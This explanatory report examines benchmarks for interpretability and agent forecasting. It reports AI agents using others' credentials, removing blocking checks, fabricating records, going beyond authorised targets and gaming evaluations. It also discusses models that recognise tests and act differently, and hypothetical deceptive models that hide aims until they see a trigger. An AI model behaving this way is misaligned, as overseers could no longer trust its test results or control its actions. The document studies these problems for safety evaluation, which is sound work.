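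Karvonen and colleagues tested three white-box tools on behaviours that nobody had planted, and the tools did not improve forecasts. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, but this did not help. In four published cases where a tool had suggested a hypothesis for researchers to check by other means, they found that Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Suggesting such hypotheses is a common defence of these tools.

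The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise concludes that current tools give no clear gains to AI investigators, but it bases this on Karvonen and colleagues' work, so it isn't independent evidence. The tools are also still changing. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests whether these tools can reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint misled a model, and expose a fabrication. Scores improved when the tools could use activity from several layers and positions in the model. Scores also rose early in the tools' training, but some fell as training continued. Without known answers to check against, a developer might have assumed that more training was always better.

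### Do planted properties resemble natural ones?

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples, which may leave unusually clear traces. A model trained to keep the word "gold" secret may have internal activity related to gold even in an unrelated conversation, so an investigator can simply look for concepts that are out of place. In Karvonen and colleagues' natural cases, the cause was usually a detail of the prompt, so nothing seemed out of place.

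Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method affects whether interpretability tools can detect a planted quirk. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training so that the quirk appeared about equally often with every method. The tools' success still varied widely between methods. Quirks were often harder to detect when the researchers mixed them into a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural flaw would arise. They were generally much harder to detect in models that had learned them by imitating another model's replies.

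Szablewski and colleagues' main tests were also easier than a real audit in one respect, because the tools could compare each model's activity with that of the model it came from. An auditor of an ordinary model may have no copy without the flaw.

However, planting a behaviour can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that many models with planted behaviours had lost some of their general abilities. The Pando models they examined scored 86% as well as the original model on a test of chat quality, and some gave no reason when asked to explain a decision. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them with a gentler method. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most, so its poor result in Pando may partly reflect damage to the models. Black-box investigators are also at a disadvantage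 when a model can't explain its decisions.

Wang and colleagues suggest reducing such damage by blending the weights of the trained model with those of the original:

blended weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

The model is the original at q = 0 and the fully trained one at q = 1. Lower values of q preserve more of the model's abilities but may weaken the planted behaviour, so the researcher has to measure both.

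One way to address doubts about realism is to include several levels of difficulty, so that a tool that works only on the easiest models gets little credit. AuditBench varies difficulty through its training methods. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents with weaker concealment, but 22.2% for models trained on demonstrations with stronger concealment. On the hardest models, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. Pando varies the number of pieces of information in the rule. When the rule had one piece, the ten examples alone gave 94% accuracy, which left little room for a tool to help. When it had four, every method scored between 57% and 61%. The middle levels were the most useful for telling methods apart.

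Designers also need to check that their levels differ in difficulty. Rahmani and colleagues rated the hidden game policies by how well they played, but stronger policies were no harder to reconstruct (a correlation of 0.10).

Even a well-graded benchmark doesn't show which level is closest to the flaws of ordinary models. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know, and recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways. A benchmark could also include natural behaviours whose causes researchers have established by experiment, as Karvonen and colleagues did. The returns agent's habit of paying when a message contains the word "unopened" would be suitable, because nobody planted it and the shop can confirm the cause by removing the word and rerunning the request.

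## Checking whether a good score requires understanding

Once a prize or a rule depends on one of these scores, people will look for the easiest way to raise it, which may not involve studying the agent. Benchmark designers should therefore search for shortcuts before they attach any reward to a score. The table lists five shortcuts and a check that exposes each one.

| Shortcut | Check |
|---|---|
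| The agent always fails and says that it will | Report the success rate, and compare agents that succeed about equally often |
| The predictor copies the behaviour of a similar model | Give the control group the same model |
| The explanation contains the answer to the test question | Choose the question after the agent has written its explanation |
| The test cases or their results have leaked | Write new cases and compare the scores |
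| Easy cases far outnumber the ones that matter | Score the rare cases separately |

An agent that always fails gets a perfect score for outcome consistency and, if it always forecasts failure, a perfect Brier score. A developer can also improve both scores by making the agent always fail only the hard tasks. If the returns agent starts passing every request like C or D to a person, and the benchmark counts that as a failure, its success rate falls from 62.5% to 47.5%. But its outcome consistency rises from 0.57 to 0.91, and the best possible Brier score for someone who knows the task improves from 0.1075 to 0.0225. The shop may prefer the more cautious agent, but nobody has learned why the old one failed.

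A predictor who has a model similar to the agent can run the test requests through it and submit the results as forecasts. Suppose a developer with such a model and an interpretability tool gets a Brier score of 0.11 on the four original tasks. Always forecasting the agent's average scores 0.234, so the developer's skill seems to be 53%. But if a control group scores 0.12 with the similar model alone, the developer's skill relative to that group, which measures the tool's contribution, is only 8%.

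An explanation can reveal the answer to a forecast. If the returns agent explains why it refused a refund for a kettle and adds that it would refuse one for a toaster, a reader can forecast the toaster case without learning the reason. The shop should also test whether the explanations improve forecasts about a different agent, as Hong and Roth did, to see how much of the benefit comes from facts about the task.

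Leaks are hard to rule out when an agent can search the web. Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are difficult to find online, after better software flagged more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. Correcting for three such answers lowered one score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a set-up with several agents, the software flagged 11 answers. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the agents still answered eight correctly. These corrections were small, but leaks may matter more in a prediction benchmark, because an agent that has trained on the test requests may behave more regularly on them than on new ones.

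### How 99% accuracy can miss every harmful action

Suppose the returns agent handles 10,000 requests and reveals another customer's address in 100 of them. One forecaster predicts that every request will be harmless. Another flags 200 requests, including 80 of the 100 in which the agent reveals an address. Having an employee check a flagged request in advance costs $1 and prevents the harm, while each revealed address costs the shop $50.

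| | Flags nothing | Flags 200 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99% | 98.6% |
| Harmful actions flagged | 0 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Cost to the shop | $5,000 | $1,200 |

The useless forecaster is more accurate, making 100 mistakes to the other's 140. The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks them correctly. The first forecaster would score 0.0099 if it gave every request a 1% chance of harm, and the second would score 0.0068 if it gave 40% to the flagged requests and 0.2% to the rest. But a difference of 0.003 would be easy to overlook in an average that also covers ordinary successes and failures.

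The benchmark should therefore report the share of harmful actions flagged and the number of false alarms. A random sample of 1,000 requests would contain about ten harmful ones, so the estimated share flagged would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Designers can add extra rare cases to the test if they score them separately or reweight them to match real traffic.

An average can also hide a weakness that an attacker would find. In some tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives an attacker n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it withstands all of them. In a separate test of malicious instructions hidden in outside material, Astra raised the average success rate per attempt from 96.23% to 99.79%. If attempts were independent, a model with the lower rate would withstand 100 in a row only 2% of the time. A model with the higher rate would withstand 100 in a row 81%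 of the time, but 1,000 in a row only 12% of the time.

Designers can score forecasts in a similar way, by the largest gap between the forecast and the observed success rate in any group of cases. With few runs, that gap is partly luck. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success in each of 100 groups, and the benchmark runs it ten times per group. There is a 72% chance that at least one group will show six or fewer successes, even though a forecast of 90% is right for all of them. Designers should rerun the groups with the largest gaps before they penalise a forecaster.

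### Hubinger's case for testing the developer's understanding

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, argued in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023) that behavioural tests would not be enough to show that a powerful model is safe. His post is mainly about models that pursue hidden aims and behave well in tests to avoid discovery. Checking a finished model for deception may mean facing a highly capable opponent, which a developer may avoid by preventing deception from arising. Hubinger worries that regulators will settle on behavioural tests by outside auditors. If models that passed were considered safe, it could become very hard to persuade developers to work on preventing deception.

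He has fewer doubts about tests of what a model can do. As he explains in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), a developer can train the model on the task, and training should correct a model that underperforms on purpose. This can fail with reinforcement learning if the model never tries the behaviour, because there is nothing to reward. Training on worked examples avoids that problem, but it requires people who can produce the examples. Neither kind of training shows what the model would choose to do by default. Ordinary behavioural tests can show that only if there is already reason to believe the model isn't trying to game them.

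Hubinger therefore proposes to evaluate whether developers understand what sort of model they have produced and why training produced it. The more capable the model, the more they would need to understand. He expects the public to find this requirement reasonable, since other industries don't normally release powerful systems they don't understand. He would also keep behavioural tests, partly because they might catch a first deceptive model that researchers could then study.

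He sets two requirements for such an evaluation. It should accept any method of gaining understanding, including an account of how training shaped the model, so that it doesn't tie developers to techniques that may become outdated. It must also require enough understanding to catch dangerous failures, which he considers especially hard because it isn't clear that anyone has yet understood a model that well. In a later comment, he adds that the evaluation should give worst-case guarantees over a wide range of situations, since a good average over a narrow range would have the same weakness as behavioural tests.

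Hubinger considers three existing techniques and finds none adequate. Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about which parts of a model's internal activity produce a behaviour. Suppose researchers think only the activity representing the purchase date makes the returns agent refuse a refund. They replace the rest with activity from other requests and check whether the agent still refuses. Hubinger objects that this test can show that the named parts are sufficient for the behaviour, but not that they are necessary. A hypothesis that every part of the model matters would always pass, because it would leave nothing to replace. The method also works with only one form of explanation, which conflicts with his first requirement.

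One commenter replies that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was experimenting with a penalty for larger explanations. An adversary also tries to restore parts marked unimportant in the explanation, and the explanation fails if restoring them changes the model's predictions much. The commenter doesn't claim that these measures address every concern. Causal scrubbing also averages over a set of inputs, so it may still miss the worst case.

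Hubinger objects to auditing games because they test tools. A developer may have an excellent tool and still not understand the model it is about to release. Hubinger would accept the games as evidence that a tool is robust.

Prediction tests come closest to what he wants, because foreseeing whether a model will turn dangerous means predicting how it will behave in new situations. But he thinks people could pass them without the relevant understanding. A good knowledge of the web text that language models imitate might be enough, or the forecaster could train a similar model and see what it does. He also sees no clear reason why people who can forecast the cases that testers can create should be able to forecast the dangerous ones.

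Hubinger suggests two other partial tests in the comments. In the first, developers try to remove an unwanted behaviour solely by leaving out some of the training data. Success would show that they know what the model learned from that data, but he concedes that retraining would be too expensive. In the second, which is possible only if AI progress is slow enough, developers have to explain each failure after it happens. This would test their understanding against real failures, but it works only if the early ones are recoverable.

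### Do forecasts of testable cases carry over to dangerous ones?

Some situations are easy for a model to recognise but impossible for a tester to create. Hubinger gives an example from Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody is known to have found. A model could behave well until it sees the two primes, which it could check by multiplying them. Testers who don't know the primes can't show them to the model. More generally, a cautious model could assume it is being tested unless it has very strong evidence otherwise.

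Correct forecasts of the returns agent's behaviour are reassuring only if the tests could have exposed a hidden rule. Suppose the shop thinks there is a 1% chance that the agent has a hidden rule to pay fraudulent claims, and the developer correctly forecasts 1,000 test runs in which it never does so. If one ordinary request in 500 would trigger such a rule, there was only a 14% chance of not seeing it in those runs, so the shop can lower its estimate from 1% to about 0.14%. But if the rule stays inactive whenever the agent recognises a test, and the agent recognises all of them, the runs would look the same with or without the rule, so the estimate stays at 1% however many tests the developer forecasts.

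Very precise forecasts, such as the probability of every action in thousands of varied requests, would plausibly require some knowledge of the agent's mechanism. But different mechanisms can still produce the same results within the permitted error, so Hubinger's objection holds against the idea that good forecasts prove an agent safe. Bad forecasts remain informative, because a developer who can't forecast harmless cases has little reason to feel reassured about dangerous ones.

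Testers can at least make the shortcuts harder to use. A regulator could write a new refund policy, keep it secret until the developer has submitted a written account of how the agent works, and then ask for forecasts of what the agent will do under the new policy. But the regulator can only test changes that it has thought of and can build, and the agent may still recognise that it is being tested.

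A rival team could also search for requests on which the developer is confident and wrong. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a similar search, in which AI agents look for misbehaviour. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), these agents found models that had used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated records. Such a search gets closer to the worst case than a random sample. If it finds nothing, the agent may be safe, or the searchers may have looked in the wrong place.

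Chan's rule bars developers from running the test cases before forecasting them. The rule could be extended to limit access to similar models, but these limits are hard to define, because nearly every new model resembles its predecessor and developers can't forget what they learned from it. The limits would also exclude some useful evidence, since a similar model may well share the flaw. Giving the control group the same model avoids both problems, but it only measures what the developer's understanding adds on the test cases.

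Testers could also give credit only for forecasts that come with a reason they can check. The developer of the returns agent might forecast that the agent will wrongly refund a gift card because the message contains the word "unopened", and that it will refuse if the customer leaves the word out. If both forecasts are right, the developer is less likely to have made a lucky guess or copied a result. The second forecast should count for more than the written reason, which may only sound good. Even if the reason is correct, it may explain only the harmless case.

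### When an agent recognises a test

The hidden rule is hypothetical, but many models do show evaluation awareness, meaning they recognize that someone is testing them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent runs and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best. In 2025, Needham and colleagues reported AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks, but they used different records and questions, so the two sets of figures don't show a trend.

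Asking models directly whether they are being tested probably shows the most they can recognise, not how often they would think of it unprompted. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly. The choice of records biased the results, because all the models tended to judge conversations with Claude models as more like real use. Even so, an AUROC well below 1 is limited reassurance, because a cautious agent with a hidden aim would not need to classify every case correctly. It could behave well whenever it was unsure and pursue its aim only in the few cases it was confident were real.

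Developers often measure a model's awareness of being tested by counting how often the model mentions it, which misses much of that awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activity of six open-weight models separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test gave no sign that it recognised the test, and the internal signal hardly correlated with what the model wrote (at most 0.19). Some of that signal may reflect differences in topic and style between the honesty test and ordinary conversations.

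Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) reports that a model may refuse a harmful request because it recognises a safety test, or comply because it thinks nothing real is at stake. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that models refused less often when researchers began the models' reasoning with the idea of a capability test rather than a safety test.

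The best evidence about agents comes from *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared how often six OpenAI models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real coding tasks. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae. The models' reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the genuine warning for a trick.

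An experiment supports that explanation. Telling the models only that they were being tested made no significant difference to their success rate, but naming the test's correct purpose moved it substantially in one direction, and naming a wrong purpose moved it substantially in the other. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models are too few to establish a general rule. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models even though it misjudged their success rates.

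Anthropic's evidence on its own models is mixed. When its researchers suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than its predecessors, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites a newer figure for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit records, the model's internal activity suggested that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't say whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

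A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured such an effect directly. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single, rather obvious trap. The line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, which may be why it had an effect when OpenAI's bare statement did not.

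A change like this could make a good prediction score much worse. Suppose the returns agent pays forbidden refunds in 2% of test runs and 20% of similar real cases. A forecast of 2% would have an expected Brier score of 0.0196 in the test, the best possible for a constant forecast. On the real cases, the same forecast would score 0.192, worse than the 0.16 from forecasting 20%. The shop should compare test results with real cases of the same kind. It should also repeat some tests with different hints about their purpose to see whether the agent's decisions change.

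Perfect results need this check as much as poor ones. After its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Astra may be much safer, but OpenAI cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. An auditor would want to know how often Astra recognised the test, what it thought the test was for, and whether it stays within its authorised targets on equally hard real tasks.

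## Turning a score into an incentive for research

A benchmark can pass all these checks and still not change what researchers work on. It attracts work mainly by letting researchers quickly see whether an idea helped and whether it beats other people's ideas, which they can do if everyone forecasts the same runs under the same rules. Better scores are also easy to publish, and a sponsor can pay researchers for them.

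The best-known example in machine learning is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs released in 2009. In the 2012 contest based on it, the winning neural network's top five guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Within a few years, most image-recognition researchers had switched to neural networks. The result depended on faster chips, but the size of the improvement was hard to dispute because all the entrants took the same test.

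Some evidence also suggests that prize money can redirect research effort. ARC Prize (2024), which runs a contest in solving visual puzzles, reports that 1,430 teams entered that year and that at least seven well-funded start-ups changed their priorities to work on the puzzles. The best score in the contest rose from 33% to 55.5%, though nobody won the $600,000 grand prize for reaching 85%. This is the organisers' own account. Scores also rose about as much on a separate leaderboard that allowed large commercial models, so the contest may not explain all of the progress. The following year's contest attracted about as many teams, but *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports 90 submitted papers, up from 47, so prizes for papers can apparently attract explanations as well as higher scores.

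Quick feedback matters more now that AI agents can do some of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults, such as deception and flattery, that public benchmarks already measure. The agents proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes, and kept improving the scores. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The improvements also carried over to larger models and to a benchmark the agents had not trained on.

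An earlier Anthropic experiment was less encouraging. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, nine Claude agents studied how a weak model can train a stronger one. On a scale where 1 means the stronger model reaches its full ability, the agents scored 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers. But when Anthropic applied the best method to one of its own commercial models, the improvement was half a point and not statistically significant. The agents also repeatedly tried to game the evaluation. The work that a score attracts is useful only if the score tracks something that matters outside the test.

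### Who gets the reward

A sponsor who wants agents to be better understood can reward the agent's developer, the maker of an explanation method, or the forecaster.

| Instrument | Who usually gets the reward | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | Forecaster or maker of an explanation method | The best score by a deadline |
| Public leaderboard | Developer of the agent | A high rank |
| Grant | Maker of an explanation method | A convincing research plan |
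| Procurement preference | Developer of the agent | A score that counts in the developer's favour when a buyer compares bids |
| Condition on training or release | Developer of the agent | A score above a threshold |

Rewarding developers for predictability encourages them to build more predictable agents, including agents that give up on every hard request. Leaderboards such as Princeton's reliability tracker therefore need to show success rates too.

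Rewarding the forecaster avoids this problem, because the forecaster can't change the agent. Stanford AIMS's *Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which accepted entries from September to November 2026, works this way. Each team submits a program that reads a description of an AI system and a question, and returns the probability that the system answered correctly. The organisers run the program on up to 1,000 unpublished results, for questions that are not in the training data, and calculate a Brier score for each system. There is no cash prize, but every team becomes an author of the final paper and the best teams present their methods. The top ten must publish their code. The contest could produce useful forecasts for buyers, but a team could win by learning which kinds of question are hard, without explaining anything about the systems.

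Paying the maker of an explanation method comes closest to paying for interpretability. It also requires the most work from the sponsor, who has to compare forecasts made with the explanation, without it, and with the best black-box alternative.

Prizes and grants also divide the risk differently. A prize costs the sponsor little if nobody succeeds, but unsuccessful teams go unpaid, which may discourage those without other funding. A grant pays for the attempt, so it can support work that no existing score would reward. Sponsors can also fund better tests. In a contest due to run until August 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, offered prizes of $50,000 to $100,000 for safety benchmark ideas. Entrants only had to submit a short written proposal, so a winning idea might still have needed a lot of work before anyone could use it.

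### What earlier programmes produced

The CNN interpretability competition, which ran from September 2023 to March 2024, paid the makers of explanation methods. The organisers planted twelve "trojans" in a convolutional neural network, a type of model often used to classify images. Each trojan made the network misclassify any image with a certain feature, or trigger, such as a small patch. Entrants submitted pictures meant to reveal each trigger, and 100 people then tried to pick the right trigger from eight options.

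Before the contest, the organisers tested nine methods for helping people identify a trojan's trigger. People using all nine together succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The organisers offered $4,000 for the best new method that reached 50%, and $1,000 for identifying each of four further trojans that they kept secret. Their final report featured four entries and a new record on the benchmark, but concluded that it was still difficult to help people diagnose trojans reliably. That is a respectable result for a prize pool of $8,000. However, the contest concerned image classifiers with planted faults, and no single picture could show why an agent paid a refund.

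DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, used grants and contracts on a much larger scale. Its explainable AI programme funded about a dozen teams from 2017 to 2021 to build systems that could explain their decisions without losing accuracy. The teams produced new methods, many experiments with users, and a public collection of software. In a retrospective, the programme's managers reported that users preferred systems that gave explanations, but performed better with them only when the task was hard enough that they needed help. The managers found no method that suited every purpose. Because the teams largely tested their methods on different problems, the programme showed broadly when explanations help but did not rank the methods as the smaller contest did.

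### The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge

The most ambitious recent contest uses an untrained neural network with random weights, which is much simpler than an agent. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit unrelated to ARC Prize, runs the contest with AIcrowd, a company that hosts research contests. In the task, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, entrants write a program that receives the weights and estimates the network's average outputs over random inputs.

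Each layer of the network calculates weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and replaces any negative sum with zero. An exact formula gives the average output of a neuron in the first layer. Suppose a neuron has two independent inputs with weights 0.6 and 0.8, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weighted sum then has a standard deviation of √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1. After negative sums are replaced with zero, the average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Estimating it by running the neuron on 100 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.06.

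Later layers are harder because their inputs are no longer normally distributed or independent. ARC's own method passes a summary of the distribution from layer to layer, including averages, correlations and some measures of how far it departs from a normal distribution. The summary has to leave out other details of the distribution, and the resulting errors build up with depth. ARC had shown that such formulas could beat sampling (running the network on many random inputs) when the network is wide but not when it is deep.

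The contest scores each program on how accurate it is and how much computation it uses. AIcrowd gives the formula as

score = mean squared error × max(floor, computation used / computation allowed)

Lower scores are better. Halving the computation improves the score as much as halving the error, until the share of the budget used falls to a set minimum. To find the correct answers, the organisers run each network on many random inputs, using about 15,000 times as much computation as entrants may use.

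AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) list the changes between rounds. Computation is measured in floating-point operations, such as a multiplication or an addition.

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Operations allowed per network | 68 billion | 272 billion | 2.2 trillion |
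| Calculations outside the official counter | Allowed, at a penalty | Allowed, at a penalty | Prohibited |
| Prize money | None | $50,000 | $100,000 |

One ordinary run of the network takes about two operations per weight, so the budget allows roughly 65,000 runs in each round. The question is whether anyone can use the weights to get a better estimate than those runs would.

The first prize for the best score is $25,000 in Phase 1 and $50,000 in Phase 2. Each phase also has a prize for the best algorithmic contribution, worth $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), this second prize goes to the method that ARC thinks most improves understanding of the problem. ARC prefers "mechanistic" methods, which work out the answer from the network's structure, to methods that rely on sampling or on carefully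 tuned constants.

### What the contest rewarded

In the warm-up, the best entries seem to have extended ARC's own formulas. In Phase 1, with four times as many layers, variations on sampling did best. Several teams exploited the fact that doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, so only the input's direction needs sampling. They replaced random inputs with about 66,000 directions spread as evenly as possible. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an entry that scored 4.2 times better than the reference score for ordinary sampling. It used the same directions for every network, so choosing them required no knowledge of the particular network.

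The formulas improved. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey of the published methods, describes one that reduced the error of ARC's earlier method by 77% on a set of 30 networks, though its error was still about eight times that of the evenly spread directions. In another experiment, a team replaced the averages and correlations in a formula with their true values at every layer. Even this unattainable version would have placed only about fifth on the leaderboard. The kind of progress ARC most wanted would therefore have earned little credit from the leaderboard alone, which is a good argument for the separate prize.

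ARC and AIcrowd responded by making the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower, so that formulas would be more competitive. jamesrahenry compared sampling with formulas in *predicting a network without running* and found them almost exactly tied at the network size used in Phase 1. With 1,024 neurons per layer, formulas stayed ahead until past 48 layers, so the 16 layers of Phase 2 should favour them. The change makes sense if the aim is to develop formulas. But if formulas win Phase 2, the result will partly reflect the organisers' choice of network.

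Some entrants found ways around the test. Two entries scored far better than any published method could explain, and the organisers removed them from the final public leaderboard. Another entrant found that the official counter didn't count some additions, used this to enter the top ten, and then reported the fault and declared the score invalid. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, on the contest's forum, marius_binner pointed out an entry that used varying amounts of computation on the 50 public networks but exactly the same amount on every private one, which suggested that its author had tuned it to the public set. The organisers replied that they would use only newly generated networks to decide the prizes.

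Score prizes also encouraged secrecy. jamesrahenry counts 20 participants, out of 311, who published their findings. One of them found that 864 of 1,405 graded entries scored better than their own, and almost all of those 864 had no description. The published reports were still detailed and built on each other. Nearly all disclosed that AI agents had run much of the research, and one author never opened a code editor.

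Submissions for Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026. A participant on the contest's forum expected the winners to be announced on 15 November, but no final ranking seems to have appeared by early December. So it is too early to say whether the wider networks led to better formulas.

### From random networks to agents

Unlike the returns agent, a random network has no training, language, tools or goal, and it takes one step instead of many. The largest networks in the contest have 17 million weights, while even a small language model has billions. Contestants also estimate an average over random noise, but the manager of the returns agent wants to know the chance of a rare mistake on real customers' requests.

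ARC started with random networks because methods for trained networks may have to build on methods for random ones. It expects trained networks to keep much of the complexity of random ones and to add structure. If researchers can estimate how the random network behaves, they could then try to adjust their estimates after each step of training. ARC also thought it would be harder to build a fair contest around trained networks, because entrants could use a lot of compute in advance to train another network to guess the answers.

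*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a method this work might lead to. Researchers would detect structure as training adds it to a model, use it to improve their estimate of the model's behaviour, and calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure. They would then train the model to reduce that probability. The method wouldn't need an example of the failure, so it could address cases that Hubinger thinks prediction tests would miss. But this is a hope about future methods, and the contest doesn't test whether the step from random to trained networks will work.

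### Paying through contracts and permits

Governments can offer developers larger rewards than a prize, because they buy AI systems and could decide which ones to permit. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that the US government fund interpretability through grants, prizes, tax credits and advance promises to buy successful products. It also recommends research agreements between agencies, AI companies and interpretability organisations to find and fix security weaknesses.

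The memo's third recommendation is that agencies prefer more interpretable systems and count poor understanding of a system as part of its cost. Suppose one agent costs $50,000 a year and another costs $46,000. If an agency expects unexplained faults to cost $3,000 with the first and $9,000 with the second, the first is cheaper overall, at $53,000 against $55,000. This result depends on the two fault estimates, which no accepted score can supply. The memo acknowledges that a procurement preference requires a ranking, and that standard measures of interpretability may be premature. It suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology could start developing them.

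Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, proposed a stricter rule in 2023. A developer would have to predict a model's output in detail before releasing the model or even continuing to train it. The government would supply a range of new prompts. For each one, the developer would predict the probability that the model would give each likely next word, without running the model or using another AI system that the developer couldn't predict equally well. If the model gave the word "unlocked" a probability of 0.04 and the developer predicted 0.05, the error on a logarithmic scale would be ln(0.05/0.04) ≈ 0.22. The average error would have to stay below a fixed limit.

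Turner argued that developers would probably need to understand a model thoroughly to pass. The rule would also penalize unpredictability, giving companies a commercial reason to build predictable models and to pay for research into predicting them. But he thought the test might be impossible to pass, and that passing it even for a two-layer model with 6.3 million weights would probably take a serious research effort.

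Turner soon dropped his claim that passing would be enough to justify releasing a powerful model, and he no longer endorses the proposal. He doesn't believe that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, produces models that deceive their developers, so he no longer considers pretraining large language models inherently dangerous. This removes his reason for the rule but leaves open whether someone who could pass the test would understand the model.

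A version for agents would have to trade practicality against difficulty. Developers might well be able to forecast whether the returns agent will pay a refund. But Turner thought that predicting only which algorithm a model would write was far too easy, and forecasting a refund decision is easier still. Chan's proposed regulator partly addresses this by comparing the developer with a control group. A wrong threshold would still do more damage in a permit system than in a contest, because it could block a safe agent or give false reassurance about a dangerous one.

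### Do targets narrow research too early?

Researchers at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that interpretability needs measurable targets. They recommend proxy tasks, which researchers can score now and expect to reflect progress on a real safety problem. Their own experience supports this. After extensive work on sparse autoencoders, they found that simpler probes were better at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. If they had judged the autoencoders only by how well they reconstructed a model's internal activity, they might have kept improving a tool that was worse at a useful job. They still allow open-ended exploration, but with a time limit and a proxy task at the end.

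Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, makes a related case for measuring AI behaviour publicly. Developers publish some results, but they use different methods and often disclose too little for anyone to check them. Transluce wants shared tests that outsiders can rerun on many models, and open data that anyone can search for behaviour the original researchers missed. Experts in fields such as medicine could add realistic cases, and critics could correct misleading tests. These changes would make it harder for one flawed score to dominate research, but they would also make prizes harder to run, because entrants need to know that the rules will stay the same until the deadline.

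The case against such an incentive is that nobody yet knows which score to pursue, and money will push researchers towards whatever is easiest to measure. For example, ARC conjectures that a mechanistic method can always estimate an average at least as well as random sampling, but it has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to find a formal substitute by asking whether some method could always do slightly better than sampling.

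The squared error of random sampling falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of samples. The sum of these errors over N = 1, 2, 3, … therefore grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. ARC hoped that a better method could always keep the sum finite. AI systems could then have searched for methods with this property without a definition of "mechanistic".

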